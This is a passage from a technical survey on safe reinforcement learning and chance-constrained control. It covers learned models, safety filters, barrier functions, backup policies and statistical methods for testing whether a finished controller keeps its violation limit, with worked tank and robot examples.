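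Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power network with 14 nodes and a battery. The controller had to keep the probability that line-overload cost exceeded a budget of 0.3 at or below 15%. With 1,500 samples per combination, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy in its candidate class every time. They also tested a learner that limited the expected overload cost to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. This limit guarantees the chance constraint by Markov's inequality, but it is stricter, and the learner returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. The chance-constrained optimum had a return of 4.464, only about 0.2% higher than the 4.455 of the best mixture under the expected-cost limit, so the main benefit of the chance constraint on this problem was that learning needed fewer samples.

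### What carries over to neural networks

Updating a neural network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for other states, including those that serve as targets for later updates, which doesn't happen with a table. The convergence result for Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm therefore doesn't extend to the networks they use for the tank, and they warn that training may diverge or end in a poor policy. They found that the estimated performance fluctuated as the weight v increased. They chose the best policy with an acceptable risk, which worked better than taking the one with the largest acceptable weight.

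Lu and Yi's second algorithm is closer to common practice. It learns a randomised policy from simulated runs by policy gradient, without estimating transition probabilities. The policy can be a neural network if it meets the assumptions, and its inputs include the remaining budget and the time. The algorithm is guaranteed to bring the expected sum of three quantities below a chosen tolerance: the gradient of the Lagrangian, the amount by which the policy breaks the tightened constraints, and the product of each multiplier with its constraint value. All three are zero at a local optimum under the usual regularity conditions. The number of samples required is proportional to the inverse cube of the tolerance, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the tolerance requires about eight times as many samples.

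This result does not bound the distance to the best policy overall. It assumes finitely many states, gradients that change smoothly, parameters that stay bounded and a starting policy that satisfies the tightened constraint. It also needs a condition that rules out points where the penalty is stationary but the constraint is violated. A designer can rarely verify these conditions for a large network.

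The algorithm therefore ends with a check that requires none of them. It simulates new runs with the finished policy and accepts the policy only if the observed violation rate is at least ρ/2 below δ. For δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the check uses 2,952 runs and accepts a violation rate of at most 7.5%. The check is valid for any policy fixed before these runs, even if its training never converged.

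## Learned models and safety filters when the dynamics are partly known

The methods in the previous section learn which actions are dangerous by taking them. Peng and colleagues' algorithm, for example, needed roughly a million simulated runs to reach 99.9% safety. On a real road, many of the early runs would have put the car too close to the one in front.

No algorithm can rule out failures during training without some prior knowledge. Suppose a tank will overflow unless its outlet valve is more than half open at the first step, and the designer doesn't know whether a higher command opens the valve or closes it. Any command that opens the valve more than halfway in one case leaves it less than half open in the other. So any controller, even a randomized one, fails with probability at least one half in at least one of the two cases. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) concede in *Safe Reinforcement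 Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* that their model-free algorithm cannot guarantee training without failures.

Designers usually either train in a simulator, where violations do no harm, or use partial knowledge of the real system to restrict what the learner may try.

### Training in a simulator

A simulator is a model of the dynamics, so the safety of a policy trained in it depends on the simulator's accuracy. Recht writes in *Reticulating Splines* that no one knows how accurate it has to be. He mentions work on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model did as well as a more accurate one, so more detail does not always help. But two systems that look nearly identical can behave very differently under feedback, and a policy may exploit quirks of the simulator that the real system lacks.

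Measurements from a robot already running under feedback may not be enough to identify its dynamics. Suppose x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), and the existing controller always sets u = −2x. The data then determine only a − 2b. The pairs a = 1.1, b = 0.3 and a = 0.7, b = 0.1 both give 0.5, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. Under a gentler policy, u = −0.2x, the first system multiplies any deviation by 1.04 at every step and the second by 0.68. The gentler policy would therefore be stable in a simulator that uses the second pair, but unstable on a robot whose true dynamics are the first. To distinguish the two, the controller would have to vary its actions independently of the state, which means exploring on the real system.

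The most popular remedy is to draw new parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, for every simulated run, which produces a policy that works well on average over those parameters. The designer still has to choose the distribution of the parameters, and Recht asks what the right distribution of a friction coefficient would be.

### Random disturbances and unknown dynamics

Averaging over parameters treats an unknown parameter as a random disturbance, although the parameter has one fixed value and a disturbance takes a new value in every run. The hidden shift in the tank's incoming concentrations lasts for a whole run, but it is still a disturbance because its value changes randomly from run to run. A miscalibrated outlet valve is the same in every run. Collecting more data therefore reduces the uncertainty about the valve but doesn't make the next shift any less random.

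Suppose ten sets of parameters are equally plausible, and a policy has a violation risk of 1% under nine of them and 91% under the tenth. Its average risk is 10%, so it satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.1 if the probability covers both parameters and disturbances. But the real plant has only one set of parameters, and if it is the tenth, every run has a 91% violation risk.

A two-level constraint keeps the two apart, as in the scenario approach:

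P_model[ P_w( x(t) ∈ S for all t ) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − β

The inner probability is over the disturbances for one fixed system, and the outer probability is over the designer's uncertainty about that system. With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the policy in the example fails the two-level constraint because its risk exceeds δ with probability 10%, which is more than β. A constraint on the average risk can enforce the two-level constraint, but only if it is much stricter. Markov's inequality guarantees this when the average risk is at most βδ, which is 0.5% here.

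The two kinds of uncertainty also grow at different rates. If the tank's inflows were independent, the level would have a standard deviation of 0.005·√t after t steps. A constant unknown error in the outflow, with a standard deviation of 0.02, would shift the level in the same direction at every step and so contribute a standard deviation of 0.002·t. This is smaller at first, but it overtakes the effect of the inflows at step 7 and reaches 0.032 by step 16, compared with 0.020 for the inflows.

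### Planning with a learned model

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a function from noisy measurements and gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is small near the data and larger far from them. In MPC it can replace the unknown part of the dynamics. Let m(x, u) be its prediction of the next mean level, σ(x, u) the standard deviation of that prediction and s the standard deviation of the disturbance. For a single step, a tightened limit that allows for both kinds of uncertainty is

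m(x, u) + k·σ(x, u) + z·s ≤ 0.75

The factor k sets the confidence in the model, and z is the Gaussian quantile for the disturbance. Collecting data shrinks the middle term but does not change the last one.

The margin now depends on the action. Suppose nearly all data from the tank come from outflows close to 0.8, where σ is 0.002, and σ is 0.010 at the maximum outflow of 1.05. With k = 2, z = 1.645 and s = 0.005, the margin is 0.012 at an outflow of 0.8 and 0.028 at the maximum. Raising the outflow from 0.8 to 1.05 lowers the predicted level by 0.025, but the larger margin cancels 0.016 of that. The planner therefore favours well-sampled actions until it has data on others.

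A planner that looks several steps ahead has to predict from states that are already uncertain. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) constructs confidence intervals for whole predicted trajectories and allows the uncertainty to depend on the action. It also requires each plan to end in a terminal set, which ensures that safe actions still exist at the next iteration. The constraints then hold with high probability throughout learning if the statistical model is reliable. The paper tests the method on an inverted pendulum and a cart that balances a pole.

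### Exploring within a region of stability

An earlier method uses a learned model to decide where the learner may collect data. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start with an approximate model from physics and a policy that is safe in a small region around a target state. The unknown part of the dynamics is deterministic, so their guarantee concerns ignorance alone. (They write δ for the probability that the model's confidence intervals are wrong, which corresponds to β above.)

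The certificate is a Lyapunov function v, which gives every state a non-negative number that is zero only at the target. In a mechanical system, v can be the energy. If every step from a state with v(x) ≤ c lowers v, the system stays in that region and eventually reaches the target.

With a learned model, the algorithm checks the highest plausible value of v at the next state for each point on a grid. This value must be below the current one by more than an allowance for the states between grid points. Suppose v is 0.50 now, the model predicts 0.40 for the next state with an uncertainty of 0.06, and the allowance is 0.02. The step passes because 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 is below 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. With an uncertainty of 0.10, it would fail. The algorithm then explores the state-action pair it is most uncertain about, choosing only from pairs that keep the next state in the region with high confidence.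 New data reduce the uncertainty, so more states pass the test and the region grows.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles, using a prior model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than at the start and still lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning. However, they found the theoretical confidence intervals too wide to be practical and used two standard deviations instead. They acknowledge that this gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all states together, so the theorem's full guarantee did not apply to the experiment. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables.

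### Intervening when the estimated risk is too high

A backup policy can replace the Lyapunov function. Wagener and colleagues let the learner propose any action and hand control to the backup policy if the proposal is too risky. Let Q_R(x, u) be the estimated discounted probability of a violation if the controller takes action u now and follows the backup policy afterwards. The backup takes over when

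Q_R(x, u) − Q_R(x, backup) > η

The rule compares the proposal's risk with the backup policy's risk instead of with a fixed limit. If the system reaches a state where the backup policy has a risk of 0.30 and the learner's proposal has a risk of 0.29, the rule lets the learner act. A fixed limit of 0.1 would reject the proposal and switch to the backup, which would raise the risk.

During training, the discounted risk from the start is at most

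Q_R(x(0), backup) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ)

where σ is the amount by which the estimate may understate the risk per step. The division by 1 − γ makes this demanding. If the backup policy has a risk of 0.02, γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.1, then η and σ together may be at most 0.0008.

The learner is meant to work without the backup later, so its record of a run ends at an intervention, with a reward of −1, while the real system continues under the backup policy. Wagener and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this altered problem never triggers an intervention, provided that every state has at least one permitted action. A policy whose return is within ε of that optimum can run without the backup, and the bound on its risk rises by only ε. But returns can be as high as 100 when γ is 0.99, so keeping ε at 0.05 allows a shortfall of only 0.05% of the largest possible return.

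Wagener and colleagues' experiment with a simulated two-legged running robot shows why training and deployment need separate guarantees. One part of the robot had to stay within a height range. A simple rule based on that part's predicted height prevented every violation during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe once the rule no longer intervened. The researchers suspect that the rule left some states with no permitted action. Policies trained with a backup policy that planned several steps ahead were consistently safe in deployment.

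Chen and colleagues do without a separate backup policy. They learn the current policy's risk V_R(x) and the amount A_R(x, u) by which an action would raise it. In the simplest version, an action has to satisfy

A_R(x, u) ≤ δ − V_R(x)

With δ = 0.2, the value used in the main experiments, an action may raise the risk by up to 0.15 if the current risk is 0.05, but must lower it by at least 0.10 if the current risk is 0.30. A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier outputs an initial action, and an iterative correction adjusts it until the condition holds.

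The correction is only as good as the learned risk estimate, which starts out untrained and improves as the agent observes violations. Chen and colleagues' proof also assumes that the policy met the safety condition before each update, but there is no reason to expect this of a newly initialised policy.

The experiments used two real robots and ran for 50 episodes per task. A Kuka arm picked fruit near a moving obstacle, and an InMoov humanoid reached for fruit. The comparison included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, and two other methods that correct unsafe actions.

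| Method | Kuka success | Kuka collisions per episode | InMoov success | InMoov collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 86% | 3.6 | 64% | 1.0 |
| Conservative Safe Critics | 42% | 1.74 | 44% | 0.62 |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 56% | 0.88 | 52% | 0.48 |
| Adaptive safeguards | 62% | 0.24 | 50% | 0.28 |

The adaptive safeguards had the fewest collisions on both robots. Chen and colleagues' claim that the safeguards also raised the success rate by 30% is harder to support. PPO succeeded more often than the safeguards on both tasks, and the Unrolling Safety Layer was two points ahead of them on the humanoid, a difference that could easily be due to chance over 50 episodes. The collision averages don't show whether the violation probability stayed below 0.2, because one episode can contain several collisions. All the published training curves come from simulation.

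### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. It limits how fast the system may approach the edge: at each step, h may shrink to no less than a fraction α of its current value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual safety filter, which selects the action closest to the learner's proposal that meets the barrier condition:

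minimise over u: ‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to: h(x(t+1)) ≥ α · h(x(t))

With h = 0.75 − y for the tank's upper limit and α = 0.8, a level of 0.65 gives h = 0.10, so the next level may be at most 0.67. If the inflow is 1.1, the outflow must be at least 0.9. The filter would raise a proposed outflow of 0.8 to 0.9 and leave a proposed outflow of 1.0 unchanged.

A valid barrier function must leave at least one allowed action in every safe state, and this choice of h does not. At the start of the published run, the mean inflow is 1.8 and the outflow can't exceed 1.05, so the mean level rises by at least 0.075 in one step and goes over the limit from any level above 0.675. To find a valid function, the designer needs to know the dynamics and the limits on the actions.

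*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) adapts the condition to random disturbances. The condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ₁ from every safe state, so a run of N steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ₁)ᴺ. For a joint risk of 0.1 over 16 steps, δ₁ is about 0.0066. In the tank example above, the required outflow rises from 0.9 to about 1.02 if the inflow is Gaussian with a mean of 1.1. If the designer knows only the inflow's mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality gives a required outflow of about 1.5, which is more than the valve can deliver.

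Mestres and colleagues derive four conditions that don't require the full distribution and compare them on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor one metre wide. The last column gives the smallest tested standard deviation of the sideways disturbance at which the filter could not find an action.

| Condition | Knowledge of the disturbance | Noise level with no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | Mean effect on h, and an upper bound on it | 0.03 |
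| Cantelli | Mean and variance of the effect on h | 0.16 |
| Hoeffding | 3,252 samples, and bounds | 0.13 |
| Scenario | 113 samples | 0.21 |

The Markov condition becomes infeasible first because, for δ₁ = 0.1, it requires the average of h(x(t+1)) − α·h(x(t)) to be at least 90% of its largest possible value. The two sample-based conditions give a two-level guarantee, in which the chance of drawing misleading samples adds up over the steps.

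With δ₁ = 0.1 and 20 steps, the theory allows up to 88% of runs to leave the corridor. Far fewer did, so the simulation doesn't test the bound closely. It also used Gaussian disturbances, which are unbounded, although the Hoeffding condition requires bounded ones. The general proof treats each state as independent of the samples, but when a filter reuses its samples, the states the robot reaches depend on them.

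In the hardware test, the filter had to keep a Unitree GO2 robot on a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, with a sideways slope covered in slippery plates. Mestres and colleagues first recorded 5,000 steps on the course to measure the disturbances. Without a filter, the robot consistently slid out of the safe set, and a filter that assumed no disturbance did not prevent this. With the Hoeffding filter, four of five runs succeeded, which is a clear improvement. However, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The guarantee also does not cover the 5,000 steps of data collection, because the filter needs those data to work.

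*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses neural networks to learn both the random dynamics and a barrier function, and uses the barrier as a constraint in MPC. The paper derives a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a finite horizon and reports better results than the baselines in simulation.

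### Filtering during training only

A safety filter that stays on after training needs accurate measurements and computing time at every step. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use the filter only in the simulator and train the policy to operate without it.

The filter uses a simplified model in which the controller sets the robot's velocity directly. If the robot is 0.5 metres from a wall and the barrier rate is 1 per second, it may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. When the policy proposes moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second, the filter halves that speed and leaves any sideways motion unchanged. The simulator executes the corrected action, and the learner receives a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.

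Yang and colleagues compared the parts of the method on a navigation task with random obstacles, measuring the percentage of 1,000 test environments in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

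The policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it, and without it did worse than a policy with no safety training. Adding the penalty largely solved this, but turning the filter off still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, which would exceed a limit of δ = 0.05. The penalty alone gave almost the same result, so the filter contributed little to the final policy here, although the gap was larger with random noise in the robot's motion, at 91.7% and 87.6%. The filter also prevented violations during training, which matters less in a simulator than on a real robot.

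They then transferred policies to a Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed 0.3-metre steps on which a policy trained without the barrier stumbled. The paper reports no success rates for these trials. Its theorem covers the filtered motion of the simplified model, so there is no probability guarantee for the humanoid.

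### How much knowledge "model-free" methods need

| Method | Needed beforehand | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| MPC with a learned model | Reliable statistical model, terminal safe set | Training, and deployment while the planner runs |
| Stability certificates | Rough model, Lyapunov function, limits on how fast the dynamics change, safe initial policy | Training and deployment, without random disturbances |
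| Backup policy | Backup that is safe from the start, estimate of its risk | Training and deployment, with separate bounds |
| Adaptive safeguards | Signal that marks violations, policy that already meets the limit | Both in theory, if the learned risk is accurate |
| Probabilistic barrier filter | Dynamics, barrier function, moments or samples of the disturbance | Any period in which the filter runs |
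| Barrier filter in training only | Simulator, simplified model, barrier function | Filtered motion of the simplified model |

Reinforcement learning needs no model in the sense that its updates use no transition probabilities, which is why Yang and colleagues call their method model-free. The method still relies on a physics simulator, a simplified model of the robot's motion and a barrier function written by hand. Only the adaptive safeguards come close to learning without a model, and they can't guarantee training without failures.

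However, the knowledge can be much less than a full model. An operator who has run the feed tank for years with an ordinary level controller could use that controller as the backup policy, and estimate its risk from each level and time step by counting violations in the plant's records. The records don't contain the risk of outflows that the controller never chose, but the level equation gives the next level for any outflow and inflow, and the records give the backup's risk from that level at the next time step. For the simple tank, the level equation and good records would be enough to decide when to intervene, as long as the level and time capture what matters about past inflows.

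## Testing whether a finished controller keeps its limit

A designer can check any finished controller by running it many times and counting the runs that violate the limits. This test does not require knowing how the controller works, so it applies to both an outflow plan from a quadratic program and a neural network. For a learned policy, it often provides the only evidence available. Geibel and Wysotzki concede that their method gives no guarantee in advance, only an estimate of the finished policy's performance.

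Let r be the controller's true violation probability and k the number of violating runs among n test runs. If every run draws its start state and disturbances independently from the distribution the controller will face in use, k has a binomial distribution with parameters n and r. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, stress that the number of runs needed does not depend on the system's complexity. A robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom needs no more runs than the feed tank for the same limit and confidence.

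### Tests without a violation

Suppose all n runs stay within the limits. If r were above δ, this would happen with probability below (1 − δ)ⁿ. To keep the chance of accepting such a controller at or below β, the designer needs

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ β, or n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − δ)

For δ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the ratio is 298.07, so the test takes 299 runs.

| Limit on the violation probability | Runs without a violation for 95% confidence |
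|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a controller's probability of violating its limit is at most δ takes about 3/δ independent runs with no violations. Dividing δ by ten therefore requires about ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% at δ = 0.01 only increases the number from 299 to 688.

The 95% means that about one in twenty controllers whose risk is just above the limit will pass the test. It is not the probability that a controller is safe once it has passed, which also depends on how many unsafe controllers the designer submits.

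A test that allows no violations also rejects many good controllers. A controller with a true risk of 0.5%, half the limit, completes 299 runs without a violation only 22% of the time. A test with the same confidence can allow one violation if it has 473 runs, or two if it has 628.

The designer can learn more by recording how close each run came to the limits. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) does this for a learned controller, using the worst results from 150,000 closed-loop experiments. For the tank, if the highest level in 299 runs is 0.73, which is 0.02 below the upper limit, the designer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of future runs will exceed 0.73.

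### Tests with some violations

When k is not zero, the Clopper–Pearson bound r̄ is the solution of

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · r̄ⁱ · (1 − r̄)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = β

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. If the true risk were higher than r̄, a count as low as k would have a probability below β. The controller passes if r̄ ≤ δ. For k = 0 the equation reduces to the rule above. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, write the same bound as the 1 − β quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which most statistical software can calculate.

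If a controller's true violation probability is exactly at the limit δ = 0.1, the violation rate observed over 1,000 runs has a standard error of √(0.1 · 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.0095. An observed rate near 10% is therefore not enough to conclude that the true risk is below 10%.

| Violations in 1,000 runs | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 70 | 8.5% |
| 80 | 9.6% |
| 84 | just under 10% |
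| 90 | 10.6% |
| 100 | 11.7% |

The controller passes with up to 84 violations. If its true risk is 9%, it satisfies the constraint but passes only about 27% of the time. At 8% it passes 70% of the time, and at 7% about 96%. A designer who has to pass this test should therefore either aim for a risk of about 7%, which lowers performance, or use more runs. With 10,000 runs, the highest violation rate that passes is 9.5%. With 500 runs, the number that *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling of Chemical Production Processes* (2022) uses to check its constraints, the highest passing violation rate for this limit would be 7.6%.

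Geibel and Wysotzki tested each learned tank policy on 1,000 runs. They report that the safest closed-loop policies kept the limits with probability 1.0, but 1,000 runs without a violation would only bound the risk at 0.3%. For one open-loop policy, they report a risk of about 9.8%, estimated by the learning algorithm, where the allowed risk was 10%. If 98 of 1,000 test runs had violated the limits, the upper bound on the risk would be 11.5%, which is more than the allowed risk.

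Simpler formulas can give an upper bound that is too low or higher than necessary. The usual normal approximation estimates the standard error from the observed rate, so after 100 runs without a violation it gives an upper bound of zero, while the exact bound is 3.0%. Chernoff's inequality is valid but loose. For 10 violations in 100 runs at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) reports a bound of 36.3% from Chernoff and 30.5% from the exact Clopper–Pearson method. For 80 violations in 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, Chernoff gives 11.9%, so a controller that passes the exact test would fail the Chernoff test. The final check that Lu and Yi propose, with 2,952 runs and a highest passing rate of 7.5%, is similarly conservative. With the exact bound, 440 runs would be enough to accept the same observed rate.

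### Tuning and testing on the same runs

The binomial calculation assumes that the designer fixed the controller before drawing the test runs. Suppose a designer trains 20 policies with different multipliers λ, tests each on 1,000 runs and reports the one with the fewest violations. If all 20 have a true risk of 10%, the best will typically show a violation rate of about 8.2%, and the chance that at least one passes is 63%, compared with 5% for a single policy fixed in advance.

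Vincent and colleagues correct for this by testing each of m candidates with a smaller error probability:

β′ = 1 − (1 − β)^(1/m)

For m = 20 and β = 0.05, β′ is 0.0026, which lowers the number of violations allowed in 1,000 runs from 84 to about 73. Choosing a policy by any means and then testing only that policy on new runs is often simpler and needs no correction. But if that policy fails and the designer adjusts λ and tries again, the second test is another chance to pass by luck.

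*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) corrects for repeated testing during tuning. Its planner puts a weight on the risk of violation, computes a plan from one set of simulated scenarios and tests it on 5,000 others. If the plan fails, or is much safer than required, the planner changes the weight and draws a new test set. It can make up to eight attempts, each with an eighth of the total error probability of 0.001. For the paper's limit of 5%, dividing by eight only lowers the number of violations allowed in 5,000 runs from about 203 to about 195.

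*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) adjusts its back-offs until the lower confidence bound on the probability of constraint satisfaction is close to the required probability. The bound is a sensible target for tuning, but the designer still needs a fresh batch to confirm the result, because a search that stops at the first satisfactory batch tends to pick one that did well by chance.

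After every training episode, Schmid and colleagues update λ using the success rate in 1,000 simulated runs, until the rate is about the required 60%. A rate of 60% in 1,000 runs has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a result at the target does not establish that the controller's true success rate is at least 60%. Small differences between settings are also uncertain. In their environment with a narrow gap, the success rate was 46% with λ = 14 and 47% with λ = 16, and the standard error of that 1-point difference is 2.2 points.

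### What to count, and from which start

A joint constraint limits the share of runs with a violation, so each run must count once, however many of its steps break the limits. For the tank with constant outflow, an average of 0.94 of the 16 steps in each run break the limits. A designer who counted steps would report a rate of 5.9% and conclude that the plan meets δ = 0.1, although 43% of runs violate the limits. Counting steps also exaggerates the amount of evidence, because violations at neighbouring steps tend to occur together. The 16,000 steps in a thousand runs are therefore not 16,000 independent trials.

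A run can also avoid violations by ending early or doing nothing useful. GS and colleagues therefore count a run as a failure if it exceeds its safety budget or does not complete its task. They designed the test for companies that buy a policy from a supplier and can only send it observations and receive actions. Because the failure count covers more than the chance constraint, a designer who needs to know r should also count safety violations separately.

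If the limit applies to each start state, the average risk can be below the limit while the risk from some states is above it. Geibel and Wysotzki's grid example averages performance over 25 start cells but requires a risk of at most 0.13 from every cell. A policy with a risk of 0.30 from two cells and 0.05 from the others would have an average risk of 0.07, so a test that draws the start cell at random would probably accept it. Testing each cell separately at 95% confidence takes at least 22 runs per cell without a violation, or 550 in total, while a single test of the average could take as few as 22. The designer does not need to correct for the number of cells, because the policy passes only if every cell does, and a cell whose risk is above the limit passes less than 5% of the time.

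When states are continuous, it is impossible to test every initial condition. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) draws the initial conditions at random in each experiment, along with the other random quantities. Its guarantee therefore covers a new initial condition drawn from the same distribution, but not a particular one that an operator chooses.

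If a randomised controller draws one of two policies before each run, the test has to repeat the draw for every run. In Schmid and colleagues' earlier example with a 60% target, drawing once and keeping that policy for the whole test would give a measured success rate of about 53% or 69%, depending on which policy was drawn. Similarly, testing one trained network provides no evidence about the next network trained with the same algorithm.

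### Violations too rare to count

A plant that completes one run a day needs ten months for 299 runs and 82 years for 29,956. A simulator is faster, but estimating a risk of 0.01% to within about 10% still takes roughly a million ordinary runs, because only one in 10,000 contains a violation. Importance sampling and splitting produce more violations per simulated run and then correct the risk estimate for the increase.

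In importance sampling, the designer simulates from a different disturbance distribution g, under which violations are common, and weights each violating run by how much likelier its disturbances are under the true distribution f:

estimate of r = (1/n) · Σⱼ 1{run j violates} · f(wⱼ) / g(wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the whole disturbance sequence of run j. The average is unbiased because drawing from g and multiplying by f/g gives the same expectation as drawing from f.

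Suppose the tank's mean level at one step is 3.72 standard deviations below the upper limit, so the risk of exceeding the limit at that step is 0.01%. The designer shifts the mean inflows upwards until the mean level equals the limit. Half of the simulated runs now exceed the limit, and a run that barely exceeds it has a weight of about 0.001. The weighted average reaches a relative standard error of 10% after about 420 runs, compared with a million without the shift.

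The shift must cover every way the controller can fail. If the designer only raises the inflows, runs in which the tank empties become even rarer. The sample will probably contain none, so the estimate will leave out that risk, yet its calculated standard error will look small. The designer can instead draw some runs with raised inflows and some with lowered ones. The Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to weighted runs, so the designer also needs a different confidence interval.

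Splitting leaves the disturbance distribution alone and divides the path to a violation into stages. For a tank that starts at 0.40, the designer might choose three intermediate levels so that about a tenth of runs reach the first, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on up to the limit. The simulator saves the state of every run that reaches the first level, makes copies until there are 1,000 again, and continues each with new random inflows. After four stages,

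r ≈ 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.0001

In the ideal case, where the chance of reaching the next level is the same from every saved state, 4,000 partial runs give a relative standard error of about 19%. The same number of ordinary runs would contain 0.4 violations on average. The saved state must include everything that affects the future, which for the tank means the past inflows as well as the level.

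Neither method suits a real plant. Importance sampling requires raising the inflow, which an operator usually cannot do at will, and it needs formulas for both distributions, or at least for their ratio. Splitting does not need the formulas, but nobody can stop a real tank at a level of 0.70 and continue from there with ten different inflows. Both methods also depend on the model of rare disturbances, which has the least data behind it. A year of daily records will probably contain no example of a one-in-10,000 event, so an estimate that is precise for the simulator may still be wrong for the plant.

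### When the disturbances differ from the model

Testing a controller in the simulator used to train it doesn't detect the simulator's errors, even with new random numbers. Suppose a controller has a risk of 8% in the simulator and slightly more than 10% on the plant. It passes the 1,000-run test 70% of the time. With 10,000 runs it passes almost always, because the extra runs only make the estimate of the simulator's risk more accurate. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) trains a policy on a statistical model of a process, then compares how well its trajectories stay within the limits on the model and on the uncertain process the model represents.

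Vincent and colleagues show that if the real risk exceeds the simulated risk by at most a, then r̄ + a is a valid bound on the real risk. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by changing how its starting position was randomized, and the bound held at its stated confidence whenever this raised the risk by no more than a. With 80 violations in 1,000 runs, r̄ is 9.6%. The tank controller therefore still passes only if a is at most 0.4 percentage points, which cannot be determined from simulated runs.

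A proof from a model has no sampling error and can cover values of δ too small to test. The Gaussian tightening for the tank guarantees its limits without any runs, but this guarantee, like the gridding bound for dynamic programming, holds only if the model is right. The table shows how the risk at one tightened limit changes if the standard deviation of the level is 20% larger than assumed.

| Risk according to the proof | Actual risk |
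|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% |
| 5% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.50% |
| 0.01% | 0.097% |

The relative error grows as the promised risk shrinks, reaching a factor of almost ten in the last row. A simulator with the same wrong standard deviation would reproduce the promised figures. A distributionally robust proof remains valid after a change that stays within its ambiguity set, but the designer has to choose the set's size beforehand, as with a.

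Tests on the real plant do not rely on the model, but they cover only the conditions during the test. A controller that passes in summer may violate its limits more often in winter, when the inflows vary more. If the designer can measure the new inflows, updating a proof is easier than repeating the plant test, because it only requires putting the new standard deviation into the formula and recalculating the margins. A plant test is still practical for moderate limits. At δ = 0.1, 29 real runs without a violation give 95% confidence that the controller keeps its limit, although a controller with a true risk of 2% would pass this test only 56% of the time.

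GS and colleagues test which changes a policy can tolerate by adding noise of increasing strength to its observations and actions. They calculate a separate bound on the failure probability for each combination of noise levels, and the combinations whose bound is below the limit form the policy's operating range. Testing 25 combinations gives 25 chances of a false pass, so the error probability has to be divided among them for the stated confidence to apply to the whole range.

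The study by Lefringhausen and colleagues shows how much a test can depend on shared assumptions. They simulated a vertical farm that had to reach a target tomato yield with 95% probability. The crop's growth parameters were unknown, so the planner combined a prior distribution with 75 days of noisy measurements and planned the remaining 25 days. In 200 simulated seasons it certified 155 plans, none of which missed the target. This result alone gives 95% confidence that a certified plan fails with probability at most 1.9%. A planner that ignored the remaining uncertainty missed the target in 119 of 191 seasons.

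However, the simulation drew each season's true parameters from the same prior that the planner used, so the result supports the calculation but does not test whether the prior describes real tomatoes. As in other schemes that re-plan, the certificate also covers each plan separately, not the whole sequence of plans, unless the designer divides the allowed risk among the revisions.

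## Choosing a method: assumptions, and results on the same task

A designer can rule out several methods based on what they know about the system and what they can measure. The table lists what each family of methods requires and what it guarantees.

| Method | Dynamics | Disturbances | Measurements during the run | State variables | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian tightening or joint optimisation | Linear equations | Gaussian, known means and covariances | None for a fixed plan | Many | Joint limit, if the model is right |
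| Distributionally robust tightening | Linear equations | Means and covariances, possibly with errors | None for a fixed plan | Many | Limit under every distribution in the ambiguity set |
| Scenario approach | Equations that give a convex problem | Independent samples of whole runs | None for a fixed plan | Many, but more decisions need more samples | Joint limit, with confidence 1 − β |
| Stochastic MPC | Same as for its planner | Same as for its planner | State at every step | As many as the solver can handle between steps | Limit for each plan; the whole run needs further conditions |
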